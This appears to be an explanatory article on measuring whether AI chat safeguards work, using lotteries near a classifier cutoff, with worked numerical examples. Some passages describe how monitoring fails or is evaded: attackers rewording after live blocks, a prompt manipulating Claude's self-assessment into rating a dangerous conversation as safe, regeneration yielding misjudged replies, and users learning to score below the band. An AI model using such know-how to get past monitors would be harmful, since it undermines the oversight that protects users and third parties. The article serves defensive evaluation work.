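3. By the same reasoning, about 300 conversations logged at 0.82 have an underlying score of 0.84, and 30 of them led to another harmful request. Subtracting these leaves 500 warned conversations with an underlying score of 0.80, of which 40, or 8%, led to one.

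4. The warning therefore prevents 4 harmful requests per 100 conversations with an underlying score of 0.80.

Real scores take many values, so simple subtraction won't work. Eckles and colleagues instead compute weights that make the underlying scores of the treated and untreated groups match as closely as possible, then widen the confidence interval to allow for any remaining mismatch. With different weights, the same method can estimate what would happen if the operator moved the cutoff, for example to 0.78.

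### What the operator must know about the noise

The method requires knowing how large the noise is and how it is distributed. The HIV analysis relied on repeated blood counts from 553 other people. An operator can estimate the noise by scoring a sample of conversations twice, which doesn't affect any user. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 0.028, the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.02, because each difference contains two independent errors.

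Underestimating the noise in the risk score is safer than overestimating it. Eckles and colleagues show that an underestimate makes the result less precise but generally keeps it valid, because the analysis counts the leftover noise as part of the underlying risk. An overestimate can lead the analyst to treat conversations as comparable when their risks differ.

The noise also has to be unrelated to what the user would do next. Random variation inside the classifier probably meets this condition. A drop from 0.82 to 0.78 because the user reworded the request does not, because people who reword differ from people who don't. Variation that depends on server load could also fail if different people write at busy times.

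Tests of language models as judges suggest that the amount of noise varies widely. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an unchanged evaluation altered 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only about a point. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, reports that 0% to 5.3% of yes-or-no verdicts flipped across five combinations of model and instructions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), models graded law exams at a setting that should remove most randomness. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost exactly the same marks each time, but the marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied. None of these models was acting as a safeguard, so an operator would have to measure the noise in its own classifier.

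If the classifier has no noise, the operator could add some to the score before comparing it with the cutoff. Eckles and colleagues give the tie-breaker design as an example of noise that the experimenter controls. Adding noise would therefore raise the same question of whether the operator may withhold the safeguard at random, whereas a classifier that is already noisy does so whether or not anyone analyses the results.

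## What goes wrong when the score is computed from the model's own output?

Many classifiers read the model's reply as well as the user's request, and some read the activations that produced the reply. The risk score then depends on the same system that the safeguard controls. A lottery can still work in this case, provided the operator finalizes the score before the draw.

### What survives

Suppose the software logs a score of 0.83 and then draws the random number, and nothing else affects the assignment. Within the band, the two arms then have, on average, the same mix of requests, replies and classifier mistakes, because all of these existed before the draw. In terms of potential outcomes, for conversations with logged scores in the band:

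expected difference between the arms = average of Y(1) − Y(0)

The comparison within the band is valid however the classifier computes the score. A poor score changes which conversations the experiment enrols. If the classifier counted the commas in the reply, for example, the comparison would still be fair, but the band would be a poor place to look for harm.

The analyst must also sort conversations by the score logged before the draw and measure outcomes equally well in both arms. The analyst can easily violate these conditions by accident when the score is computed from the model's output.

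### Replies stopped partway

A language model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, and a streaming classifier updates its score as they arrive. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a single flag blocks the rest of the reply. The final score of a blocked reply is therefore its score when the block began, and nobody knows what the score would have been if the reply had continued.

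Suppose 1,000 replies reach a score of 0.75 partway through, and a lottery stops half of them. The others continue unless their score passes 0.90, at which point the safeguard always acts. The outcome is whether the user gets dangerous help within a day.

| Final score | Stopped by the lottery | Got dangerous help | Not stopped by the lottery | Got dangerous help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 5 |
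| 0.70 to 0.90 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Above 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| All | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |

The lottery's two groups differ by 5 percentage points, which is the effect of stopping the reply at 0.75. But an analyst who selects replies with a final score in the band compares 50 out of 500 stopped replies with 10 out of 100 others and finds no effect, because both rates are 10%. Stopping a reply froze its score, so every stopped reply stayed in the band, while most of the others left it. The analyst should instead select replies by the score that led to the draw and ignore later scores.

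The probe for Sonnet 4.5 smooths its score with a moving average, so the score tends to climb in small steps. If the operator randomizes each reply as soon as its score enters the band, most logged scores will be just above 0.70, and the operator will learn almost nothing about the effect at 0.85. Scoring every reply at the same point, such as after 100 words, gives a wider spread of scores. Users in both arms see those first 100 words, so the words don't bias the comparison, but they may already contain something dangerous.

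Alternatively, the system can generate the whole reply before showing any of it, score it once, and then make the random draw. Users wait longer, but graders can read the full reply in the log even when the safeguard withholds it.

Whichever method the operator chooses, graders should judge harm by the text that reached the user. In a test on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged the reply at any point. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. If the classifier flags a reply after four of the five steps in a set of dangerous instructions, the user already has most of the instructions.

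### Replies regenerated until one scores low

A system could also respond to a high score by having the model write another reply. Suppose the chat service lets the model write up to three replies and sends the first one that scores below 0.70. A conversation enters the lottery only if all three score in the band.

Suppose the service receives 1,000 borderline requests from harmless users and 100 from people seeking dangerous help. Each reply to a harmless user has a 30% chance of scoring in the band, and each reply to a dangerous one has a 90% chance. All other replies score below the band. With one attempt per request, 300 harmless users and 90 dangerous ones enter the lottery. With three attempts, a user enters only if all three replies score in the band, so the chances fall to 0.3³ and 0.9³, and about 27 harmless users and 73 dangerous ones enter. The dangerous share rises from 23% to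 73%.

The lottery is still fair, but its result now applies to a different group of people. If a warning deters casual users better than determined ones, its average effect will shrink when the operator turns regeneration on, even though the warning works as well as before on each kind of user. The operator should therefore keep the number of attempts fixed during the experiment, log every score, and report the result as applying to conversations that stayed in the band through all three attempts.

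The comparison is biased if the safeguard regenerates replies and the log keeps only the last score. Treated conversations then leave the band whenever a new reply scores low, while similar untreated ones stay. The treated conversations that remain are the hardest cases, which makes the safeguard look useless or harmful. Sorting both arms by the score of the first reply fixes this, because the model writes that reply before random assignment.

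Regeneration also selects for replies that the classifier misjudges. If the classifier detects 80% of harmful replies and its errors are independent, it catches all three harmful replies only 51% of the time (0.8³). In the other 49% of cases, the user receives a harmful reply with a low score. Fewer harmful replies would probably get through in practice, because three replies to the same request resemble each other and the errors are therefore not independent.

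### When 0.80 changes its meaning

A score based on replies can drift even if the classifier stays the same. If an update makes the model more cautious about chemistry, the same questions produce milder replies and lower scores. A conversation that scores 0.80 after the update may involve a more dangerous request than one that scored 0.80 before it.

The classifier can also change, as Anthropic's did after Fable 5 launched. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a reporter who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Outsiders can't easily tell what changed in such cases.

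Recalibrating the cutoff doesn't restore the old meaning of the scores, because two classifiers can refuse the same share of conversations without refusing the same ones. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

An update during the experiment can also create a false effect if the operator changes the treatment probability at the same time. Suppose the safeguard has no effect on harm. In June, 2,000 conversations enter the band, the treatment probability is 0.5, and harm follows 12% of them. An update then brings milder conversations into the band, and the operator raises the probability to 0.8. In July, another 2,000 conversations enter, and harm follows 6% of them.

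| Month | Treated | Harm among treated | Untreated | Harm among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 | 120 |
| July | 1,600 | 96 | 400 | 24 |
| Both | 2,600 | 216 (8.3%) | 1,400 | 144 (10.3%) |

The combined figures show a false reduction of 2 percentage points because most treated conversations come from the milder month. Comparing the arms within each month gives the right answer, as does inverse-probability weighting with the logged probabilities. If the treatment probability had stayed at 0.5, the combined comparison would also have been valid, although it would have averaged over two different kinds of conversation.

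Freezing both the model and the classifier avoids this mixture during the experiment. To use the result after an update, the operator needs to know which new scores correspond to the old band. Reviewers can grade a sample of conversations scored near 0.80 from each version and check whether the same share is dangerous. Even if the shares match, the kinds of danger may differ, so briefly repeating the experiment gives better evidence.

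### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic has had the model itself score its output. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each of Claude's replies. Claude then generates an assessment that covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, the priority for human review and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

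On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model working from written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two models. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, presents the 78% as the share of potential violations caught and omits the comparison with the stronger classifier.

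Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 624. If both models have the same blind spots, self-assessment also misses the other 200, and its true detection rate is 62%. If it catches 78% of those 200 as well, the rate is 78%.

When harm is rare, a false-positive rate of 1% can also mean that most flags are false positives. If the stronger classifier flags 500 out of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment flags 390 of those and about 995 others. About 72% of its flags are therefore on conversations that the stronger classifier did not flag.

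According to the Chinese article, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude then trained in simulated conversations, earning rewards for correct verdicts and categories and for priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. In a test of four models of different sizes, detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell, which suggests that Claude had learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics.

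Self-assessment did much worse when used to block attacks as they happened. According to 凤凰网, it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a live block shows attackers what triggered it and lets them try another wording. Anthropic instead runs it in the background, groups the flags by organisation each night, and passes accounts with several serious flags to its safety team.

A tie-breaker experiment could hypothetically use Claude's self-assessment as its cutoff score. This would suit a safeguard that acts after the reply, such as human review of the account. Conversations with the highest priority scores would always go to reviewers, those with low scores never would, and a lottery would decide for the scores in between. Claude finishes its reply before it produces the score, so the safeguard can't change the text being scored. The experiment also couldn't measure the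 effect of blocking the reply, because the user would already have read it.

The priority score wouldn't have to be a well-calibrated probability for the lottery to work. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases rated at 80% turn out positive. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, sees no reason to expect this of a language model's stated confidence, and suggests feeding the model's verdict into a simple regression trained on known cases. If the score is the only input and a higher score means more risk, the regression changes the scores but not their order, so the operator could enrol the same conversations with or without it. Calibration would still help the operator choose a sensible band.

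A bigger concern is that some dangerous conversations may score too low to reach the band. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that the same model both answers and judges. A prompt that manipulates Claude into giving a dangerous answer may also manipulate it into rating the conversation as safe. A small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from that prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Both can be true, since much large-scale misuse may involve no attempt to manipulate the model's judgement.

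In the experiment, successful manipulation would push a conversation's score below the band. The comparison among the remaining conversations would stay valid, but the operator might conclude that review works well even though it never reaches the most skilled attackers. A score that also uses a separate classifier would bring some of their conversations back into the band. Cunningham and colleagues tested this kind of combination on about 7,000 recorded attacks. A probe and a separate classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and their errors were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

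### When the grader makes the same mistakes

Independence matters even more for the outcome. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as Claude models with special instructions or extra training. Claude models also grade Claude's replies in the company's pre-release safety tests, with human review as a further check. If an operator uses related models to compute the score and measure the outcome, the models may make the same mistakes.

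Suppose a toxicology student enters the band because the classifier mistakes coursework for an attempt to poison someone. A related model that grades the student's later requests is likely to make the same mistake. The band collects people like this student, so the grader's false-positive rate there can be far higher than in ordinary traffic. For any grader:

measured rate = false-positive rate + true rate × (detection rate − false-positive rate)

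Error rates that are the same in both arms shrink the measured effect but can't create one. The table assumes that a warning lowers the true rate of further harmful requests from 12% to 8%. The last column uses the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Grader | Detection rate | False-positive rate in the band | Measured without a warning | Measured with a warning | Conversations needed per arm |
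|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 880 |
| Errors unrelated to the score | 80% | 5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 1,900 |
| Errors shared with the score | 80% | 40% | 44.8% | 43.2% | 15,100 |

When the errors are shared, the operator needs about eight times as many conversations as when they are unrelated, and could easily dismiss a warning that prevents a third of further harmful requests. These error rates are invented, but an operator can estimate the real ones before the experiment by having people grade a few hundred conversations from the band.

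### A 24% reduction with no effect

A safeguard that changes the wording of replies can make the grader's errors differ between the arms. Response steering, a safeguard Anthropic described in 2025, could do this. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, the system can add instructions that change how Claude answers. These instructions might make Claude's tone cautious and academic without reducing the dangerous detail in its replies. A classifier that measures the outcome by reading those replies could then make different errors in each arm.

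In this hypothetical example, 10% of conversations in each arm contain dangerous help, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It detects 80% of the dangerous conversations written in Claude's usual style but only 50% of those in the academic style.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous and detected | 80 | 50 |
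| Harmless but flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Measured as dangerous | 125 (12.5%) | 95 (9.5%) |

Measured harm falls by 24%, although the safeguard prevented none. The lottery formed comparable arms, but the safeguard then changed how well the classifier could detect harm. More data would only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer. With 2,000 conversations per arm, the gap is already about three standard errors.

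The same problem could arise if self-assessment measured the outcome of a fallback. The model that had the conversation also assesses it, so in the fallback arm a weaker model would both write the replies and judge them. In Anthropic's test, smaller models detected much less, so measured harm could fall only because the judge was worse. The model also reads the whole conversation when it assesses it. Under response steering, that could include the added instructions, which would reveal the arm.

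Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges the general problem that the company's comparisons of model safety are only as sound as the tests behind them. When the company calls one model safer than another, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built.

### Measuring the outcome another way

The most direct remedy is to use the earlier procedure's blind human grading on every conversation in the band. This is expensive but feasible for a few thousand conversations. Graders should look for specific usable details, such as quantities or working code, because a cautious tone can mislead people as well as classifiers. A separate model could do the first round of grading, but only if the operator has checked that it detects harm equally well in both styles.

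Reports from users or victims don't depend on a classifier reading the reply. If the safeguard is meant to stop scams, for example, the operator could count accounts that victims later report. Later events, such as a confirmed fraud or a malicious program found in use, are better evidence. But such reports and events are rare and slow to arrive, and many cases are never discovered. The operator also has to check that the outcome doesn't depend on the original classifier. Account bans, for instance, are circular if staff ban whoever the classifier flags.

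If the operator has to rely on the classifier, people should audit its errors separately in each arm. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the treated arm, the corrected rate is (9.5 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 10%, which is the true rate. If the operator audits only untreated conversations and assumes the same 80% detection rate for both arms, the treated arm's corrected rate is 6%, and the correction makes the false effect larger.

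Checking only the flagged conversations has a similar result. Reviewers would confirm 80 dangerous conversations per 1,000 without the safeguard and 50 with it, an apparent reduction of 38%. But they would miss the dangerous conversations that the classifier passed, which make up about 5.5% of all passed conversations with the safeguard and 2.3% without it.

A small audit may not be enough to detect the false effect. If each arm has 2,000 conversations and reviewers check every flagged one but only 200 of the others, the corrected difference has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, more than half the size of the false effect. This is another reason to grade every conversation in the band if possible.

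The operator can also test the classifier before the experiment, without involving any users. The operator can take 200 replies from attack testing that people have already judged dangerous, rewrite them in the style the safeguard produces without changing the dangerous details, and run the classifier on both versions. A fall in detection from 80% to 50% would be obvious in a sample of that size. But the rewritten replies may not match what the safeguard produces in real conversations, so an audit is still needed even if the classifier passes this test.

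## What goes wrong when the intervention changes later scores?

Logging the score before the draw protects the comparison based on that draw. But many services score a conversation at every turn, and a warning at turn one changes what the user writes next and how the model replies. Those changes affect the score at turn two, so the safeguard has helped determine who is in the band by then.

### Who comes back

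Suppose 2,000 conversations score in the band at turn one, half from determined users and half from casual ones, and a lottery gives 1,000 of them a warning. Without a warning, 60% of the conversations in each group score in the band again at turn two. A warning leaves that rate unchanged for determined users but lowers it to 10% for casual ones.

| At turn one | Determined users who return | Casual users who return | Determined share of returners |
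|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 86% |
| Not warned | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 50% |

Suppose also that 20% of determined returners and 10% of casual returners get dangerous help, and that nobody else does. Then 65 of the 350 warned returners (19%) and 90 of the 600 unwarned returners (15%) get dangerous help. The warning reduced the number of people who got dangerous help from 90 to 65 per 1,000, but an analyst who compares the rates among returners will conclude that it did harm. The rate is higher among warned returners because the warning kept casual users from returning, so those who did return were a riskier group.

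Any filter that depends on events after the draw, such as keeping only conversations with at least two triggers, can cause the same mistake. In Twitter's experiment, people cancelled a smaller share of replies at later prompts than at the first. This mistake may explain part of that result, because the people who see a fifth prompt are those who kept writing offensive replies after the first four. Prompts may also become less effective with repetition.

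Randomizing again at turn two gives a valid comparison, whatever happened at turn one. If chance selects half of the 950 returners for a warning, determined users make up about 63% of both halves. The result still depends on the turn-one lottery, because that lottery affected the mix of users who returned. Suppose a warning at turn two lowers the rate of dangerous help by 2 percentage points for determined users and 6 for casual ones. The average effect among these returners is 3.5 points. That average would fall to 2.6 points if the operator later warned everyone at turn one, and rise to 4 if it warned nobody at turn one.

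### One draw or many

The simplest solution is to randomize each conversation once, when it first enters the band, and keep that assignment for every later score in the band. The analyst then counts every conversation from its first entry, including those that never return to the band. This estimates the effect of warning at every trigger in the band rather than at none, for conversations grouped by their first score in the band. It can't show which warnings made the difference.

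Randomising accounts applies the same idea to everything a person does on the service. It estimates the effect of being under the rule for the whole follow-up period, including carry-over between conversations, such as when a warning on Monday changes what someone asks on Tuesday. Accounts need to be randomised again for any later experiment. If the operator reuses the old assignment, accounts in the warned arm will already have had months of warnings, which will have changed which of them still reach the band.

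A *micro-randomised trial* instead randomises each participant again whenever treatment is possible. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) describes the design for phone messages, such as suggestions to walk within the hour. Each participant may be randomised hundreds or thousands of times. The trial estimates the effect of a single message soon after it arrives.

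*The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (Dempsey, Liao and colleagues, 2017) adapts this to treatments triggered by a predicted risk that earlier treatments may have changed. Its example is a ten-day study of people trying to quit smoking. Participants wear sensors for ten hours a day, and an algorithm classifies each minute as stressed or not, which gives 6,000 possible times per participant to randomize treatment. The treatment is a phone notification prompting a stress-reduction exercise, and the outcome is the share of the next hour spent stressed.

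Stressed minutes are much rarer than calm ones, so with a single treatment probability, most notifications would arrive at calm moments. The study therefore uses a separate probability for each state, chosen to average 1.5 notifications a day in each. A chat operator could likewise set a separate probability for each range of the risk score, since high scores are usually rarer than low ones.

In the smoking study, nobody can get a second notification within an hour of the first, so a simple comparison would be between getting a notification now and possibly getting one a few minutes later. Dempsey and colleagues instead compare two short "excursions" from the usual lottery, one with a notification now and no more for the rest of the hour, and one with no notifications for the whole hour.

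One way to estimate this is to apply inverse-probability weighting to the moments with no further treatment. This works when treatments are rare. But if a chat service tosses a coin at every trigger, only 1 in 32 conversations with five more triggers will have no further warning, and each of those gets a weight of 32. Dempsey and colleagues caution that the required sample can become impossibly large when the effect of interest involves a treatment pattern very different from the one in the trial.

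Repeated draws also let people retry until they avoid the safeguard, as with the fallback in the earlier example. Repeated draws therefore suit a warning better than a block, because people gain little by avoiding a warning.

### Showing risk forecasts to AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, and each action changes the situation for the next one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether risk forecasts help such agents. A language model predicted the consequences of an action the agent was considering. The agent worked without forecasts, with forecasts it could request and ignore, or with a gate that blocked actions forecast to be risky until the agent revised them.

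This was a benchmark comparison, with no cutoff experiment or lottery among users. Four models attempted digital office tasks and simulated household tasks under each condition. The table shows their scores out of 100 on the digital tasks.

| Model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
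| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Optional forecasts lowered the safety score of two models. The gate raised the score of all four models by 3 to 10 points, but used about six times as many tokens as running without forecasts. On the household tasks, the gate increased the share that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, while the share fell for the other three models.

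Some of the smaller differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra safely completed 27.5% of the household tasks without forecasts and 22% when they were available. It never requested a forecast in these tasks, so the content of the forecasts can't explain the gap.

The gate's benefit didn't always depend on accurate forecasts either. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. With reversed forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that completes so little has few opportunities to break a rule. An operator testing such a gate should therefore measure completed work as well as safety, and could include an arm with meaningless forecasts as a placebo.

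Checking one action at a time also didn't make whole tasks safe. In another test, the software first tried each action in an isolated copy of the environment, so the feedback was based on the action's observed effects. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and violations still occurred later in the tasks. To learn how a gate affects total harm, an operator should randomise whole tasks rather than individual actions.

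### Refitting a classifier on outcomes it changed

A safeguard can also change later scores by affecting the data used to train the next classifier. When Stripe blocked a charge, it never learned whether the charge was fraudulent. An operator that shows a warning does see what happens next, but the warning may have changed the outcome. A classifier trained on those outcomes will underestimate the risk of the conversations that the warning helped most.

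This matters for scores that predict later events, such as whether an account will commit fraud. If reviewers label a message by reading what the user wrote before the safeguard acted, the safeguard can't change that label, but it can still change which messages people send later.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A successful safeguard instead makes the predicted harm less likely, so the prediction looks wrong.

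Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose one type of request has the same risks of harm without and with a safeguard, and the operator refits the classifier every month on the previous month's outcomes. If the cutoff is 30%, the initial score of 50% triggers the safeguard, and harm falls to 10%. The next classifier scores these requests at 10%, so the safeguard is no longer triggered and harm returns to 50%. The score continues to alternate between 50% and 10% indefinitely.

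A gentler response can settle down. If the share of these requests that gets the safeguard equals the score, then:

next score = 50% − 0.4 × current score

Successive scores are 50%, 30%, 38%, 35% and 36%, approaching 35.7%. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that both patterns can occur in a more general model and argue that neither is desirable.

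Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if refitting it on the data it produces gives the same model. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the measure of prediction error is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. The hard cutoff in the example breaks the second condition, because lowering the score from 31% to 29% raises harm from 10% to 50%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, even without that condition, an operator can reach stability by retraining repeatedly and then choosing at random among the successive models.

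Stability is the wrong goal for a safeguard's risk score, because the operator needs to know the risk without the safeguard. A score of 35.7% is stable and accurately predicts the harm that occurs, but at that score nearly two thirds of these requests go without a safeguard that would cut their risk from 50% to 10%.

### Recovering the original risk

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies models that strongly influence their own data. In the simplest version, the average outcome is a baseline that doesn't depend on the model, plus a feedback coefficient times the current prediction. In the gentler example, the baseline is 50% and the coefficient is −0.4. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the feedback is strong, and that three successive models are enough to recover the baseline and the coefficient.

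The first three scores were 50%, 30% and 38%, so the score changed by −20 and then +8 percentage points. Dividing 8 by −20 gives the coefficient, −0.4. The original risk is therefore 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 50%. The operator has recovered this figure without randomly withholding the safeguard from anyone.

The method assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the prediction, which is false under a hard cutoff. With that cutoff, the scores were 50%, 10% and 50%, so the same calculation gives a coefficient of −1 and an original risk of 60%. Hardt also shows that the calculation fails if the environment changes between models, as it will if attackers come and go.

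The feedback can also change the order of the scores. Suppose a second type of request has a 40% risk with or without the safeguard. Its score stays at 40%, while the first type's score settles at 35.7% despite its original risk of 50%, so retraining ranks the requests that the safeguard helps below those it doesn't.

### What hospitals have learned

The clearest examples come from medicine, although most of the numbers come from simulations. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises one study of models that predict death and kidney injury. After one retraining, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it classed correctly. In another scenario, it lost 8% to 15% because the kidney model was in use. An operator with several safeguards could have the same problem, because each safeguard changes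 the outcomes that the others' classifiers learn from.

A classifier can also seem to get worse even though nobody has retrained it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the prediction looks like a false alarm.

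In simulations by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, this effect distorted measured recall by about 40% and measured precision by about 65% when alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16. The model itself hadn't changed. Their correction for precision amounts to:

precision without the intervention = observed precision + harm prevented per flagged case

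If harm follows 30 of every 100 flagged cases and the safeguard prevents it in another 20, the precision corrected for prevented harm is 50%. Ansari and colleagues estimate the prevented harm from ordinary medical records, which requires data on everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. A tie-breaker lottery could provide the estimate without that data, but only for cases in the band.

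A harmful rule can look accurate when its predictions help cause the outcomes they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Patients with a predicted chance of 9% don't get it and die, so the model, once retrained, gives similar patients a 0% chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model may be doing good even if it becomes worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. An operator therefore can't judge a safeguard by whether its classifier stays accurate.

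### Keeping some outcomes unchanged

The lottery leaves some cases without the safeguard, so the safeguard hasn't altered their outcomes. The operator can refit the classifier on these cases, using the same kind of weights as Stripe. The lottery band contains no cases above 0.90, so the new classifier has to extrapolate above that score unless the operator also runs a randomised slice in that range.

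Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a *holdout set* of randomly chosen patients who don't get a risk score, so that researchers can fit the next version of the score to their outcomes. Their main example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use the score to help decide who should take aspirin. Because aspirin lowers the risk, refitting the score on treated women would make their risk factors look less dangerous than they are. They stress that patients who had a score but went untreated can't replace the holdout set, since doctors probably had reasons for not treating them.

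Their ethical argument is that a holdout set limits the harm from poor predictions to the people in it, whereas a biased update affects everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm can grow as slowly as the population to the power 2/3, so a population eight times as large would suffer only about four times the harm. The argument is weaker for AI safeguards because the people harmed may never use the service. Ansari and colleagues also object that once doctors rely on a tool, withholding it may put patients at risk.

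Scotland's health service faced this problem with a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. General practitioners could already see the third version while researchers were collecting data for the fourth, so help prompted by the old score may have led the new one to underestimate some patients' risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving doctors the higher of the two scores, which makes predictions slightly less accurate. In the alternating example, the original score of 50% would then keep the safeguard in place, even long after the danger had passed.

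### Users who adapt

People may learn roughly what triggers a safeguard and keep their scores below the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues treat this behavior, in which people change their own characteristics in response to a classifier, as a special case of performative prediction.

Suppose a safeguard prevents 40 of every 100 harmful outcomes when it acts, and 30% of dangerous users then learn to score below the band. The safeguard now prevents only 28 of every 100. The lottery will still show a 40% reduction, because the users who evade the safeguard are no longer in the experiment. A check for bunching in the scores may reveal them if they score just below the band, but not if they score much lower. Human review of a random sample of low-scoring conversations would give better evidence.

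Adaptation also takes time, so a one-day outcome mostly measures how people respond before they adapt. Following randomised accounts for a month would capture what people learn from their own warnings, but not what they learn from public advice, because that advice reaches both arms. People may also adapt more when every account in the band gets the safeguard than when only half do.

New users may respond differently from the existing users in an experiment. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Performative Learning Theory*. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. They prove that changing the world through predictions trades off against learning from it.

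### Effects on other users

Advice that spreads between users is one form of spillover, in which one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Spillover can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose 12% of users would make another harmful request without the safeguard and 8% would with it. If a quarter of the exempt users hear about the safeguard and behave as if they had it, the exempt group's rate falls to 11%, and the measured reduction is 3 percentage points instead of 4.

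But suppose people with the safeguard pass some of their requests to friends with exempt accounts, raising the exempt rate to 14%. The measured reduction is then 6 points, but this includes harm that moved to the exempt arm and was not prevented. Requests could not move this way after a full launch, because no one would have an exempt account.

In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial, rather than a tie-breaker, designed to measure such effects on X in Nigeria. The trial included 73,136 users who had engaged at least twice with posts that a classifier scored as ethnic hate. For 140 days, users in the treatment group could receive adverts in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate.

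The researchers grouped users who often mentioned each other into 4,253 clusters and assigned whole clusters at random. They then switched each person's assignment with a probability of 0.18, so that some treated users had mostly untreated neighbours and some untreated users had mostly treated ones. Without this step, everyone in a cluster would have had the same assignment, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of a person's own adverts from the effect of their neighbours'.

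Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group. Only 45.8% of that group received an advert, which implies an estimated 5.5% reduction among those who did. About three quarters of the reduction persisted from May to August 2024. However, the treatment group's total posting fell by 4.6%, so the campaign may have led people to post less without making their posts less hateful.

Jahani and colleagues found no spillover among the participants. Participants had little opportunity to affect one another, because only 3.4% of the accounts they reposted were in the experiment, and most of those accounts changed from month to month.

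Jahani and colleagues also looked at 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience that was in the treatment group, reposts of its hateful content fell by 2.9% among participants and 2.1% among other users, though the estimate for other users is uncertain (p = 0.075). They estimate an average reduction of about 53% when they apply the per-point effect to the accounts' actual audiences.

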